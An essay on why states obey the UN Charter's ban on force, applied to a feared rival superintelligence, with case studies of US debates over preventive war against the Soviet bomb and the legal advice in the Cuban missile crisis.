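# Why states obey the rules on the use of force, and which restraints could survive fear of a rival's superintelligence

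## The rule against force and how to tell whether law restrains a state

The United Nations Charter, the organisation's 1945 founding treaty, forbids member states to attack one another except in self-defence or when the UN Security Council authorises it. No police force enforces this rule, yet states have gone decades without attacking neighbours they could easily have beaten. Lawyers and political scientists have long disagreed about whether the law is part of the reason. Advances in AI raise the question of whether, if a great power believed that a rival was about to build superintelligence (AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks), the law against attacking that rival would make any difference.

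Some strategists want states to deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage them, a proposal called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction. The historical evidence comes from governments that faced something similar, such as the United States while the Soviet Union was building its bomb, or Israel while Iraq and Syria were building reactors. Interpreting that evidence requires knowing first what the law forbids, and then what would count as the law having an effect.

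### What the Charter forbids

Article 2(4) of the United Nations Charter bars all UN members from threatening or using force against another state's territory or political independence, or in any other way that conflicts with the UN's purposes. Because the ban covers threats, an ultimatum such as "stop that training run or we will bomb the building" falls under it even before any attack.

One exception to the rule against force is action authorized by the Security Council. Under Article 39 the Council decides whether a threat to the peace exists, and under Article 42 it may order action by air, sea or land if sanctions and other peaceful measures would not be enough. The phrase "threat to the peace" is broad enough for the Council to approve a strike against a danger that is still years away. But Article 27 requires nine of the fifteen members to agree, including all five permanent ones (China,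 France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). A party to a dispute must abstain when the Council is merely recommending a peaceful settlement, but not when it decides on force. Each of the two likeliest contenders for superintelligence, China and the United States, can therefore veto a strike on itself, so this exception is of practically no use between them.

The Charter's drafters intended the Security Council to have troops to call on. Under Article 43, members promise to supply them through special agreements, but no member has ever concluded one.

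The other exception is Article 51, which preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". The right lasts until the Council has taken the measures needed to restore peace, and a state that uses it must report to the Council at once.

### Striking early

Lawyers distinguish two kinds of strike made before an enemy has attacked. A pre-emptive strike is meant to forestall an attack that the striker believes is about to happen, for example because enemy bombers are on the runway with their engines running. A preventive strike is meant to stop a rival from gaining a capability that it might use later.

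On the ordinary reading, a preventive strike fits neither exception, because nobody has attacked or is about to, and the Council has not authorised it. Pre-emption is harder to classify. The words "if an armed attack occurs" seem to exclude it, but the word "inherent" seems to allow for an older customary right that the Charter did not create and arguably did not narrow. The usual source for that right is an 1841 letter by Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, about a British raid on an American steamer, the *Caroline*. Webster demanded a necessity so instant and overwhelming that it left no time to deliberate. Lawyers who accept the customary right today generally require an imminent attack, no other way to deflect it, and a proportionate response. Elizabeth Zoller, a law professor quoted in *Pre-emption and the Use of Force in International Law*, thinks Article 51 itself can plausibly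 be read to imply a right of pre-emptive self-defence.

The International Court of Justice (ICJ), the UN's principal court, has twice declined to settle the point. In 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States, it expressed no view on imminent attacks because neither side had raised them. It did the same in the *Case Concerning Armed Activities on the Territory of the Congo* (2005).

The ICJ was more direct about preventive force when it ruled on Uganda's military presence in Congo. Ugandan troops had been fighting rebels near the border in eastern Congo with the Congolese government's consent, which ended by 8 August 1998 at the latest. On 11 September the Ugandan High Command drew up a paper resolving to keep its forces there to secure five "legitimate security interests", including denying Sudan the use of Congolese territory and being ready for "irresponsible threats of invasion".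 The ICJ called these needs "essentially preventative", observed that only one of the five concerned acts that had already taken place, and found that the aims were not consistent with self-defence under international law. It also found that Uganda had committed a grave violation of Article 2(4). Uganda also lost on the facts, so this is not quite a clean ruling against preventive force. The cross-border attacks it complained of came from a rebel group, and the judges saw no satisfactory proof that Congo's government was involved.

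The phrase "about to build superintelligence" can mislead because it suggests an imminent attack, when only a capability is imminent. A country that finishes training a powerful AI system has no more attacked anyone than a country that finishes building a reactor. On the ordinary reading, a strike on its data centres would therefore be preventive, even a week before completion. A government seeking a legal justification would have to argue that the time between having this technology and using it is so short that the victim would have no warning of an attack.

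Advocates of preventive force have long made that argument. They hold that some harms are so large that waiting for them to become imminent means waiting too long, and that acting early may kill fewer people. An essay on the Brookings website (2016) defends preventive force on policy grounds as a rare but legitimate response to the most dangerous threats. Defenders of the ordinary reading reply that a threat that is not imminent leaves time, by definition. The worried state can take its evidence to the Security Council, and if the Council refuses to act, it can still try persuasion, deterrence or containment. They add that letting one state strike based on its own forecast would give every state the same right.

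The advice to go to the Security Council works fairly well for a suspicious reactor in a middle power. It is nearly useless between two permanent members, because either can veto a resolution. The point about equal rights, however, is stronger between them. If the United States may bomb a Chinese data centre because of what it might produce, China may bomb an American one for the same reason, and both have the means.

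### Why counting does not settle it

The best-known claim about compliance comes from the American international lawyer Louis Henkin, who wrote in *How Nations Behave* that almost all nations observe almost all of international law almost all of the time. Two other American lawyers, Chayes and Chayes (1993), remarked in *On Compliance* that nobody, so far as they knew, had ever supplied evidence for this claim, and that it would be hard to design a statistic that could. A count would have to weigh Iraq's respect for the borders of Turkey, Jordan and Saudi Arabia (though Iraqi troops did cross into Saudi Arabia during the 1991 war) against its invasions of Iran and Kuwait. Most states, on most days, have no wish to attack anyone, so a high rate of compliance reveals almost nothing about what happens when a state badly wants to.

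The opposing claim is just as hard to test. Realists hold that states pursue power and security and keep their promises only while it suits them. Machiavelli thought a prudent ruler could not keep his word where doing so would damage him, and Hans Morgenthau, a leading realist of the twentieth century, wrote much the same of modern states and their bargains. To test this, a researcher would need a measure of a state's interest that does not depend on what the state went on to do. Chayes and Chayes doubted that any calculation could produce one. Contemporary realists count a good reputation and the hope of reciprocity among a state's interests, which lets them explain almost any kept promise after the event.

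On this view, both claims are background assumptions rather than findings, and a scholar should choose whichever is more useful for the task. The Chayeses wanted to make treaties work better, so they assumed that states generally tend to comply. That seems reasonable for people who draft treaties, but one of their own reasons for it makes it less reassuring in a crisis. They argue that governments lack the resources to keep recalculating whether compliance serves their interests, so governments follow the established rule unless there is convincing evidence that circumstances have changed. Credible news that a rival is close to superintelligence would be such evidence.

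Realism has softened since Machiavelli. *Treaty Compliance and Violation* (Simmons 2010), a review of the research, reports that realism still tends to supply the null hypothesis that studies must disprove, but that realists now more often call law a by-product of interests than call it irrelevant. The dominant view among scholars who treat states as rational actors is that an agreement without an outside enforcer lasts as long as each party gains more by continuing it than by ending it. Reciprocity and reputation enforce such an agreement, but only if the parties care about later benefits. A government that expects to be at its rival's mercy in two years has little reason to value what mutual restraint would bring in ten.

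The general claims may be impossible to prove, but individual decisions leave records. These include minutes of meetings and memoranda arguing against a strike, which archives release decades later.

### Coincidence, conformity, compliance, obedience

Harold Koh, a Yale law professor who later became the US State Department's legal adviser, distinguished four ways conduct can match a rule, using the example of driving on the left in Britain.

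A driver might keep left by coincidence, without knowing the rule. Coincidence could explain one driver on an empty road, but hardly millions of drivers. A driver who knows the rule might follow it when convenient but feel little obligation to do so, which Koh calls conformity. In compliance, the driver follows the rule to gain a reward, such as cheaper insurance, or to avoid a penalty, such as a traffic ticket. In obedience, drivers have made the rule their own, as most British drivers have, and keep left even on an empty road with no police nearby.

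Four states that refrain from bombing a rival's laboratory look the same from outside, even if their reasons differ. One never thought of it (coincidence). Another had the law in mind but also had no great wish to strike (conformity). A third wanted to strike but feared sanctions or the loss of an ally (compliance). In the fourth, officials regarded a surprise attack in peacetime as something their country does not do (obedience). The differences show only when conditions change. Coincidence and conformity give way as soon as a strike becomes attractive. Compliance lasts while the penalty outweighs the gain, and a government that sees superintelligence as a matter of survival may judge that no penalty is large enough. Only obedience does not depend on weighing the two, although governments can lose this habit too.

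### Four questions for each case

The same four questions can go to every government that considered an early strike, whether it struck or held back:

1. Did the people deciding know that the law barred the strike?
2. What does the record show them saying about law as they decided?
3. Would their other reasons have been enough without it?
4. How did they justify themselves, and how did other states respond?

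Knowledge of the rule is the easiest relation to establish, but it proves the least. A state's restraint is a coincidence if it doesn't know the rule, but showing that it does know still leaves any of the other three relations possible.

The record should be read with more suspicion, and the ICJ's practice is a decent guide to doing so. According to the ICJ's *Summary of the Judgment of 19 December 2005* (2005), the judges in the Congo case preferred evidence from the time, given by people with direct knowledge, over material prepared for the lawsuit, and they gave particular attention to admissions that hurt the side making them. Uganda shows why this matters, because its generals wrote about security interests in 1998, while its lawyers in The Hague years later spoke of self-defence against armed attacks. Someone who had only the lawyers' speeches would think the generals had been considering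 Article 51.

A cabinet's silence about the law is also hard to interpret. Ministers who have fully absorbed the ban on aggressive war may never mention it, just as British drivers do not discuss which side of the road to use. A sceptic will take the same silence as proof that nobody cared. It helps somewhat to check whether anyone proposed a strike at all, who did, and whether colleagues treated the suggestion as ordinary or shocking.

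The hardest question is whether a government's other reasons would have been enough without the law. Simmons describes the same problem in the statistical research: states write treaties for a purpose, so it is hard to tell how much of their later conduct to credit to the treaty and how much to the purpose. A government that decides against a strike usually has many reasons, such as the risk that the bombers will miss, the enemy will retaliate or the intelligence is wrong. If those reasons would have stopped it anyway, the case cannot show whether law mattered. Cases where the military arguments favoured striking and the government still refused are much more informative. It is also possible to undercount the law's influence. When a minister says "our allies would never forgive us", and the allies would be unforgiving because the attack was illegal, the prudential reason depends on the law.

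Justification matters because a government that claims self-defence, even on thin grounds, accepts that it must justify its use of force to the world. The Center for International Policy's *Operation Epic Fury, Regime Change, and the Collapse of Legal Constraint*, an opinion piece, argues that Washington long offered such justifications, even strained ones, but has recently stopped. On how the public responds, Simmons cites survey experiments by the political scientist Michael Tomz in which people were much more likely to oppose a policy after hearing that it broke international law. She warns that such opinions do not easily turn into electoral pressure.

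### The mechanisms on offer

Scholars disagree about what, if anything, makes international law restrain states. Realists argue that law itself does not, and that states that appear to obey it are acting on power and interest. The Chayeses, in their managerial model, attribute most breaches to unclear rules, weak capacity or delay, and recommend discussion and help over punishment. Thomas Franck, a law professor at New York University, argues that a rule exerts a "compliance pull" on states to the degree that they see it as made and applied by right process. In Koh's theory of transnational legal process, repeated interaction and interpretation bring international rules into a state's domestic law and habits, a step he calls internalisation. Reputation theorists point to what a state loses later if a breach makes others trust it less or fear it more.

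Securitization and desuetude are two ways restraint can fail. Securitization means presenting an issue as a threat to survival so that an audience accepts measures outside the ordinary rules. Desuetude means that a rule loses its legal force because states have widely disregarded it for a long time, and some lawyers think this process is already well advanced for Article 2(4).

The remaining explanation, national self-image, has the least to do with law. On this explanation, a state obeys because its leaders and public are convinced that, unlike other countries, theirs does not start wars by surprise.

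## The United States and the Soviet bomb, 1945 to 1954: preventive war as un-American

Between 1945 and 1949 only the United States had atomic bombs, yet it did not attack the Soviet Union to stop it from building one. A common explanation is that Americans saw surprise attack as un-American, something dictators did, as Japan had done to them at Pearl Harbor in 1941. Scott Silverstone, a political scientist at the US Military Academy, calls this belief a norm against preventive war and supports his case with strong quotations. But the United States would probably have fared badly in such a war for most of those years, and the risk of losing could have been enough to deter it without a norm.

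### The monopoly, 1945 to 1949

Proposals to strike the Soviet Union while only the United States had the bomb began within months of Japan's surrender. According to Silverstone (2003), in *Can Democracies Initiate Preventive War?*, the intelligence committee serving the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended a nuclear attack if Soviet industry and science came to suggest a capacity for an "eventual attack" on the United States. It recommended the same if the Soviet Union became able to defend against an American attack. In 1946 General Leslie Groves, who had directed the American bomb project, said that a "ruthlessly realistic" country would not let any power except a firm ally make atomic weapons, and would act early to destroy the means of making them.

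Some civilians agreed. The philosopher Bertrand Russell, who later campaigned against the bomb, thought a great-power war was inevitable and would be less terrible if it came before both sides had nuclear weapons. James Burnham, an anti-communist writer, argued that a sudden blow was a moral duty if it would save lives and shorten the war.

The most official proposal came from the board that evaluated the 1946 atomic tests at Bikini. As Gentile (2000) recounts in *Planning for Preventive War, 1945–1950*, the board concluded in 1947 that the country had to revise its "traditional attitudes toward what constitutes acts of aggression", because offensive measures would generally be the only effective defence. It wanted legislation that would redefine aggression and require the president, after consulting the cabinet, to order an atomic attack to prevent one on the United States. The Joint Chiefs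 bracketed those paragraphs when they sent the report to President Truman, noting that the decision was political and his to make, and preventive war never became official policy.

During the Soviet blockade of Berlin in 1948, Defense Secretary James Forrestal and the air force chief, General Hoyt Vandenberg, recommended that Truman consider carrying out Broiler, a war plan that required about a hundred atomic bombs. Planners expected it to cause seven million Soviet casualties. The United States had fifty bombs and thirty-two bombers to deliver them. A year earlier it had thirteen bombs, and in April 1947 the chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission told Truman that none was ready for immediate use.

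Truman tried to keep the bomb from spreading by means short of war. His government sought control of the world's known uranium, and in 1946 it proposed the Baruch Plan, under which the United Nations would have controlled all nuclear industry and the United States would have given up its own bombs. Stalin rejected the plan. Truman never ordered a crash programme to build the forces needed for a preventive war.

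### The Soviet test and the rebukes of 1950

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. The following April, a group of State and Defense Department officials led by Paul Nitze finished NSC-68, a paper that shaped American strategy for decades. They wrote it for the National Security Council, the president's main forum for foreign and military policy. They estimated that the Soviet Union had between ten and twenty bombs and would have two hundred by mid-1954, when it could land at least a hundred on American targets. They also thought the Soviet system was implacable, and they expected American forces to become steadily less able to deter it. Those premises could support an argument for fighting soon.

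Nitze's group rejected preventive war, which they defined as "a military attack not provoked by a military attack upon us or our allies", and considered it obvious that most Americans found it unacceptable. They thought the public would probably rally once the fighting began, but that responsibility for a surprise attack would be "morally corrosive", and that many people would doubt that the war was just or that their government had honestly tried for peace. They concluded that the United States could go to war only in response to aggression so plain that the overwhelming majority of Americans would accept the need.

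In much of that passage, the officials predict that the public would find a surprise attack wrong, without saying that they themselves would. The public's disapproval is also a practical difficulty for any government that expects a long war.

Two months later North Korea invaded the South, and some senior officials began to argue for preventive war again. Louis Johnson, the defence secretary, who was about to lose his post, did so in private. Francis Matthews, the Secretary of the Navy, said in a public speech at the Boston Navy Yard on 25 August 1950 that the country should be willing to pay any price for peace, "even the price of instituting a war to compel cooperation for peace". The government disowned the speech, but Matthews kept his job.

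General Orvil Anderson, who ran the Air War College, lost his job. A few days after Matthews spoke, Anderson told a reporter that civilisation demanded action and that, given the order, he could "break up Russia's five A-bomb nests in a week". Vandenberg, who was still head of the air force and had recommended considering Broiler two years before, removed him. Anderson had been lecturing since 1947 that destroying the sources of enemy airpower was a form of defence, and he had kept his post until he spoke to the press.

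The rest of the leadership then publicly rejected preventive war. George Marshall, who replaced Johnson, argued that the moral advantage of not attacking first outweighed any military advantage of attacking first. General Omar Bradley promised that the United States would not wage preventive war even on an archenemy. Truman called preventive wars "weapons of dictators, not of free democratic countries like the United States".

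### Eisenhower reopens the question

Dwight Eisenhower, who became president in January 1953, had no such reflex. The Soviet Union tested a thermonuclear device that August. In September Lewis Strauss, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, answered the president's questions in a secret paper, *Atomic Energy Commission Memorandum to President Eisenhower on Soviet Thermonuclear Capabilities* (1953). That month Eisenhower also sent his Secretary of State, John Foster Dulles, a memorandum about where the arms race was leading.

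Dulles had proposed a spectacular effort to relax tensions because he doubted that a free country could demand as much of its people as a totalitarian one. Eisenhower shared this concern and wrote that the cost of an indefinite contest would drive the United States either to war or into some form of dictatorship. The government would then have to consider, he wrote, whether its "duty to future generations" required it "to initiate war at the most propitious moment that we could designate".

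Truman held that a democracy does not start wars. The same attachment to democracy gave Eisenhower a reason to consider starting one, because he feared that decades of armed waiting might end American democracy.

Eisenhower repeatedly returned to the question of preventive war. Churchill said that people who really thought the Russians meant to destroy the free countries should perhaps act before the Soviet Union had as many bombs as the United States. Eisenhower reportedly replied that this ought to be considered. At a National Security Council meeting on 24 June 1954, he asked whether the United States should "now get ready to fight the Soviet Union", and added that he had raised this before and had never done so facetiously.

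Seven weeks later, a television reporter asked Eisenhower about preventive war. In *The President's News Conference* of 11 August 1954, he replied that the term, if it meant anything, meant a quick police action to avoid a later cataclysm, and that nuclear weapons had made this impossible. Several cities would lie in ruins, with many thousands dead and no transport or sanitation. "That isn't preventive war; that is war," he said, adding that he would not listen seriously to anyone who proposed it.

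Chalmers Roberts of the *Washington Post* noticed that Eisenhower's objections were all military and asked whether he had others. Eisenhower answered with a story about a monk who had seven reasons for leaving the church. The first was that the church had thrown him out, so nobody needed to hear the other six. Eisenhower added that there were "all sorts of reasons, moral and political and everything else" against preventive war, but that it was so unthinkable that he didn't need to give them.

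By the end of the year Eisenhower had signed NSC 5440, a policy paper that ruled out preventive war for the United States and its allies, along with any "acts intended to provoke war". Silverstone attributes the decision to three considerations, none of which he counts as a norm. American forces could no longer prevent Soviet retaliation that would kill millions of Americans. Eisenhower did not know what anyone would do with the world after winning such a war. And he saw no way to get a declaration of war from Congress in secret. The second consideration is harder to classify than Silverstone allows, since horror at a ruined world is at least partly moral. The journalist Jonathan Rauch takes a view closer to Silverstone's in *Learning From Ike*, calling Eisenhower a "cold-blooded realist".

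### What officials could say, and to whom

The general theory behind the self-image explanation comes from Randall Schweller, another political scientist. He claims that every great power that started a preventive war, from Sparta to Nazi Germany, was undemocratic, and he gives two reasons. First, citizens must fund a war and die in it, so they resist one that nobody has yet provoked. Second, an elected government's policies must eventually conform to the public's moral values, which condemn killing huge numbers of people on a guess about future safety. Silverstone points out that only the second reason is specific to preventive war, because voters dislike the taxes and deaths that come with any war.

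Polls partly support the theory. In July 1950, weeks into the Korean War, 79 per cent of Americans opposed declaring war on the Soviet Union and 15 per cent favoured it. In August 1954 Gallup asked about attacking while the United States still had the advantage in atomic and hydrogen bombs, and 76 per cent disagreed while 13 per cent agreed. Two months later 64 per cent expected a major war sooner or later, so a feeling of safety doesn't explain their opposition. But no pollster asked people why they objected. Some may have found the idea immoral, and others may have hoped that the war would never come.

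The documents show better than the polls how a norm of this kind could work. In classified papers and closed meetings, officials could propose almost anything. Admiral Ralph Ofstie urged a heavily nuclear preventive war in a memorandum to the navy's General Board, and no scandal followed. But even in private, advocates tended to avoid calling it preventive war. When Forrestal passed the Bikini report to Truman, he wrote of atomic "retaliation" against an attack that had not yet happened. In an official study of the bombing of Japan, which he mainly wrote, Anderson argued that an enemy commits an overt act of war when it builds a force intended to destroy America eventually, a definition under which bombing first counts as self-defense.

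Officials could not recommend preventive war in front of the press or voters. Eisenhower raised it with Dulles, Churchill and the National Security Council, then told reporters that he would not listen to anyone who raised it with him. The norm did not stop the president from considering preventive war, but it made preparing the country for one very hard, and Nitze's group had concluded that the United States should not fight without public support. The norm also made advocacy risky for serving officers, at least those who spoke to reporters.

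A sceptic could argue that Anderson was removed for contradicting official policy in public, not for advocating preventive war. Generals who do this tend to get into trouble whatever the policy is, and Gentile writes that Vandenberg acted because Anderson had openly challenged containment and terrified the public. Matthews, a civilian who said much the same thing, kept his post. But Marshall and Truman appealed to morality and national character as well as to their authority over policy.

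Pearl Harbor's influence was more mixed than the self-image explanation suggests. It led many Americans to see surprise attack as treachery, and in 1962 Robert Kennedy argued against bombing Cuba by comparing it to Pearl Harbor. *Historical Trends on Preemption*, a 2008 report for the Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment (University of Maryland, author's name redacted), attributes part of this revulsion to the deceit involved, since an attack without warning betrays an understanding that the two countries are at peace. But some military planners concluded from 1941 that, because total war could arrive without warning, the United States should detect an enemy's intention to attack and strike before its bombers took off.

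### Too few bombs, and Soviet armies near Europe

The rival explanation is that a preventive war looked unlikely to work. In 1949 a committee reporting to the Joint Chiefs estimated that atomic attacks on seventy Soviet cities would destroy 30 to 40 per cent of Soviet industry but would not break the population's will, and might even strengthen it. Meanwhile, Soviet forces could overrun much of Western Europe. American planners in 1948 hoped to make a fighting retreat and hold them at the Rhine.

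NSC-68 contains the same worries. Nitze's group judged that American forces could probably deliver a powerful blow and "open the road to victory in a long war" (Federation of American Scientists, *NSC 68*). The group also thought that the Soviets, once they had consolidated their hold on Western Europe, might attack the British Isles by air, invade Spain and Scandinavia, and push further into the Middle East. Soviet forces might also be able to prevent another Normandy landing (Air & Space Forces Magazine reprint). In The American Yawp's extract, *NSC-68* (1950), the officials said that both "practical and ideological considerations" led them to prefer means short of war.

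Historians disagree about how much weight to give strategic and moral reasons. Marc Trachtenberg's article "A Wasting Asset" (1988–89), named for the shrinking American nuclear lead, is the main account of how seriously officials took the problem. Silverstone reports that Trachtenberg credits both strategic obstacles and moral opposition. George Quester, in *Nuclear Monopoly* (2000), concludes that democratic norms account for the decision not to attack. The Pentagon's 2008 report calls moral aversion to starting a war probably the most important reason that the United States did not use its monopoly.

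That report also contains a good argument against relying too much on American military weakness to explain why the United States did not attack. People who discuss the 1940s often treat it as obvious that the United States could not have exploited its nuclear monopoly. This is hard to reconcile with the assumption, taken for granted in discussions of later nuclear rivalry, that each side must be able to retaliate or the other might attack. If a state that cannot retaliate is in such danger, then the Soviet Union was in danger in 1948, and the absence of an American attack needs an explanation.

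A believer in the norm can add that the shortage of bombs was partly a choice, since Truman's government could have built a larger arsenal faster if it had wanted a preventive war. But Truman also believed that the United States would stay decisively ahead for years, which gave him little reason to rush. George Kennan, the diplomat who devised containment, gave another reason for patience. He thought Stalin was far less of a gambler than Hitler, and he expected Soviet ideology to decay if the West kept it from spreading.

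The order of events is harder to reconcile with the self-image explanation. Truman rejected preventive war on moral grounds in 1950, when the US armed forces were too weak to make it attractive. The rearmament that followed took about two years to change the military balance, and by then he was nearly out of office. Eisenhower inherited the stronger position and did not share the moral objection, but by 1954 the Soviet Union could retaliate. No president in this period had a promising military option and turned it down because it was un-American.

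Silverstone conceded much of this in 2003. He wrote that America's moral limits "were never truly put to the test" before 1949. He also judged the early Cold War an unfair test of whether democracies can start preventive wars, partly because the only kind available would have meant killing civilians on an immense scale with nuclear weapons. His 2007 book, *Preventive War and American Democracy*, apparently makes a stronger claim. According to the publisher's description, the norm had a "decisive restraining effect" but had vanished by the early 1990s. The 2003 position is easier to defend on the evidence from this period. The American decision on China's much weaker programme in 1963 and 1964 is a better test of the stronger claim.

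### The Constitution and the Charter

The United States had helped to write the UN Charter and had ratified it in 1945, so its leaders must have known about the ban on force in Article 2(4). Yet they hardly mentioned it when they discussed preventive war, and Nitze's group, Marshall, Truman and Dulles all gave other reasons for opposing such a war. Nitze's group appealed to what Americans would find just. Marshall spoke of moral advantage and Truman of dictators. Dulles, who objected to preventive war more consistently than Eisenhower did, wrote that no man should take it on himself to decide that mankind would benefit from the deaths of tens of millions.

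Eisenhower's press conference comes closest. Asked about breaking off relations with Moscow, he defended the United Nations and spoke of the "great thoughts" in its Charter. The next question was the one about preventive war, and he did not mention the Charter in his answer or when Roberts invited him to add to his military reasons.

Eisenhower did worry about American law, because the Constitution gives Congress the power to declare war. Congress debates in public, so he thought it practically impossible for members to assemble, deliberate and vote on a surprise attack without warning Moscow. Kennan similarly argued that too many people would have to know about an attack beforehand to keep it secret. The need for a vote in Congress can restrain a president who has no moral objection to attacking, but only if he thinks the law requires one. Truman, for example, had sent troops to fight in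 Korea without a declaration of war.

Law may have influenced these officials indirectly. "Aggression", their word for what dictators did, was a legal charge as well as a moral one. In 1946 an international tribunal that included an American judge had convicted German leaders of waging aggressive war. The Bikini board wanted to change the definition of aggression by statute, which would have been pointless if nobody cared about the old one. But the board treated aggression as a matter of American attitudes and legislation, and in the passages Gentile quotes, it did not mention the country's treaty obligations.

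The Charter's prohibition was also less complete than the later debate might suggest. *Historical Trends on Preemption* points to Articles 53 and 107, which made exceptions for action against the defeated Axis states and so allowed an attack on a resurgent Germany before it attacked anyone, but not on the Soviet Union. The report also traces the moral objection to preventive war to Woodrow Wilson and the planning of the League of Nations in 1919, and suggests that disapproval was stronger then than in 1945. If that is right, Americans in 1950 were following a conviction that existed before the Charter codified it.

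## The Cuban missile crisis, 1962: the managerial model of compliance

In October 1962, American officials considering an attack on Cuba spent a whole morning debating the law on the use of force. Their predecessors had hardly mentioned that law when considering preventive war against the Soviet Union. The Soviet Union was secretly installing nuclear missiles on the island, ninety miles from the American coast. President Kennedy's advisers disagreed about whether to bomb the sites, invade, or use the navy to stop further deliveries. The State Department's lawyers advised that the missiles were not an "armed attack", and that the United States needed approval from the Organization of American States (OAS), the regional body for the Americas, before using force. Kennedy chose a naval blockade, which his government called a quarantine, and the OAS approved it.

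The department's Legal Adviser was Abram Chayes, on leave from Harvard Law School. He and his wife, Antonia Handler Chayes, also a lawyer, later set out the managerial model in their 1993 article and in a 1995 book, *The New Sovereignty*. They designed it mainly for treaties on matters such as pollution, trade and arms, where a typical breach is more like a missed deadline than an invasion. But they also used the missile crisis as an example, so it is a fair test of the model.

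### Why states tend to comply

Chayes and Chayes attribute states' general tendency to comply to efficiency, interests and norms. The efficiency comes partly from not recalculating every decision and partly from bureaucratic habit. Once a government ratifies a treaty, its officials treat the text as one more rule to follow. Those who dislike the rule usually argue about what it means, because it is hard to persuade others to break it outright.

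The argument from interests is that a state need not sign a treaty that harms it, so most treaties already suit their members fairly well. Negotiation can also change what a government sees as its interests. Before the 1985 convention on the ozone layer, the State Department had to clear the American position with nine other bodies, including NASA and the Environmental Protection Agency, and then bargain with other governments. If members keep breaking a treaty negotiated this way, Chayes and Chayes suspect that the original bargain was bad.

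As for norms, governments generally accept that they ought to keep their promises. The Chayeses imagine the Soviet Union building a system to shoot down missiles. Without a treaty, the United States would have responded militarily or politically. If the system had broken a treaty, Americans would have been outraged, and cooperation on other subjects would have suffered for years. For the Chayeses, the best evidence of a sense of obligation is the care governments take in drafting treaties, which would be pointless if nobody expected to be bound. A realist could reply that careful drafting is just as useful to governments that feel no obligation, since a clear text lets everyone see when retaliation is due.

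The Chayeses also argued in *The New Sovereignty* that a government needs other governments to accept it as a member in good standing of many international arrangements, because few states can now get what they want on their own. A serious breach puts that standing at risk.

### Breaches without bad faith

Even if states generally mean to comply, they often fall short. Chayes and Chayes think deliberate defiance is rarely the reason and that three other causes are more common.

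One is ambiguity. The main postwar trade agreement, for example, prohibited import quotas. When American steelmakers demanded protection from Japanese competition, the Nixon administration's lawyers devised an arrangement under which Japanese producers "voluntarily" limited their sales. The United States had imposed no quota, and whether it had broken the agreement was open to interpretation.

Another cause of noncompliance is lack of capacity. Four years after governments signed the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 agreement to cut chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, only about half its members had fully reported their use of those chemicals. Most of the others were developing countries that could not gather the figures without technical help.

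The last is time lag. A treaty that requires economic change cannot take full effect at once. The 1985 ozone convention asked for little beyond research and cooperation. The Montreal Protocol required a 50 per cent cut by 2000, and in 1990 the members agreed to a complete phase-out by the same date. A government that was on its way to complying could look like a violator if judged on any single year.

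The Chayeses treat these causes as legal defences, so if the other parties accept the excuse, there was no violation. Their remedies address the causes. Better procedures for settling disputes reduce ambiguity, and technical and financial help builds capacity. Transparency about what each government is doing should, over time, bring national policies closer to the agreed standard.

All of this contributes to what Chayes and Chayes call jawboning. The other parties ask the suspect state to explain itself and then test its reasons, in public and in private. If the rule was unclear, they clarify it, and if the state lacked money or expertise, they offer some. Eventually the state runs out of excuses and must choose between complying and openly defying the rule, which Chayes and Chayes call "a very uncomfortable position for even a powerful state". They suggest that Iraq's repeated retreats in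 confrontations with UN weapons inspectors may be an example. The example is weak, because Iraq had just lost a war and was under heavy sanctions. Chayes and Chayes do not rule out sanctions in flagrant cases, but they think sanctions cost too much, are too hard to organise and work too unreliably to explain ordinary compliance.

### How the legal advice bore on the air strike

Chayes described his office's reasoning in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age*. A blockade uses naval force against other countries' ships, so the United States needed a justification under the Charter. The obvious one was self-defence, but Article 51 refers to an armed attack. If Soviet missiles in Cuba were an armed attack on the United States, then American missiles in Turkey and Italy could count as an armed attack on the Soviet Union.

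The lawyers therefore turned to the OAS, whose members had agreed in the 1947 Rio Treaty that they could act together against threats short of an armed attack. The lawyers concluded that the United States could use force only if the organisation approved it first.

This advice formally applied equally to a blockade, an air strike and an invasion. But it was a much greater obstacle to the last two, because they depended on surprise, which Washington would lose if it asked Latin American governments to vote first. Chayes thought the advice was "tantamount" to ruling out both, at least as a first move. It did not rule out bombing Cuba later if the blockade failed.

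The State, Justice and Defense departments each studied the legal questions in August and September, as the Soviet build-up in Cuba grew but before American aircraft photographed the missile sites. Chayes recalled that their conclusions were mostly similar. Later, Llewellyn Thompson, who had just returned from serving as ambassador in Moscow, told the Executive Committee, the group advising Kennedy, that the United States needed a good legal argument because the Soviets liked legal arguments. Chayes's deputy, Leonard Meeker, worked through the night to prepare one. The next morning Meeker, Deputy Attorney General Nicholas Katzenbach and Dean Acheson, President Truman's former Secretary of State, argued the law in front of the committee. Chayes, who was absent, compared it to a moot court.

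Chayes and Chayes write that it would be "foolish" to say that the legal position determined Kennedy's decision. They claim only that it contributed to the debate that led to the quarantine. In the WGBH interview, Abram Chayes called the decision "over-determined", because so many considerations favoured the milder response. Advisers who wanted a blockade stressed the law, while those who wanted to bomb Cuba either said that Article 51 allowed it or dismissed the law as irrelevant.

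Kennedy also had strong non-legal reasons for restraint. Nobody could guarantee that an air strike would destroy every missile. The United States had overwhelming conventional superiority around Cuba and many more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union, but Kennedy still worried that a few Soviet warheads might reach American cities. Chayes thought this fear, however remote the danger, was one of the main things holding the president back. It could well have restrained him without any legal advice.

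Robert Kennedy, the president's brother and Attorney General, also raised a moral objection. He said he did not want John Kennedy to become an American Tojo, referring to the Japanese prime minister at the time of Pearl Harbor. According to Chayes, General Maxwell Taylor, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, agreed that a surprise attack would be wrong and suggested warning the Cubans before bombing them.

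Taylor's answer shows how the moral objection differed from the legal one. Robert Kennedy was appealing to the conviction that had counted against preventive war in the 1950s, that Americans do not attack by surprise. A warning would have at least partly satisfied him, but not the lawyers, who wanted a vote. It would also have given the missile crews time to hide their weapons or prepare them for launch. The legal and moral objections had different grounds, but both made it harder to attack in secret, and an air strike was most likely to work if it was kept secret.

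### Constraint, justification and organisation

Chayes's 1974 book, *The Cuban Missile Crisis*, is the standard account of law's part in these events. He argued that law can affect a crisis by constraining what a government does, giving it a way to justify its actions, and supplying organisations and procedures through which to act. The advice against a surprise attack was a constraint.

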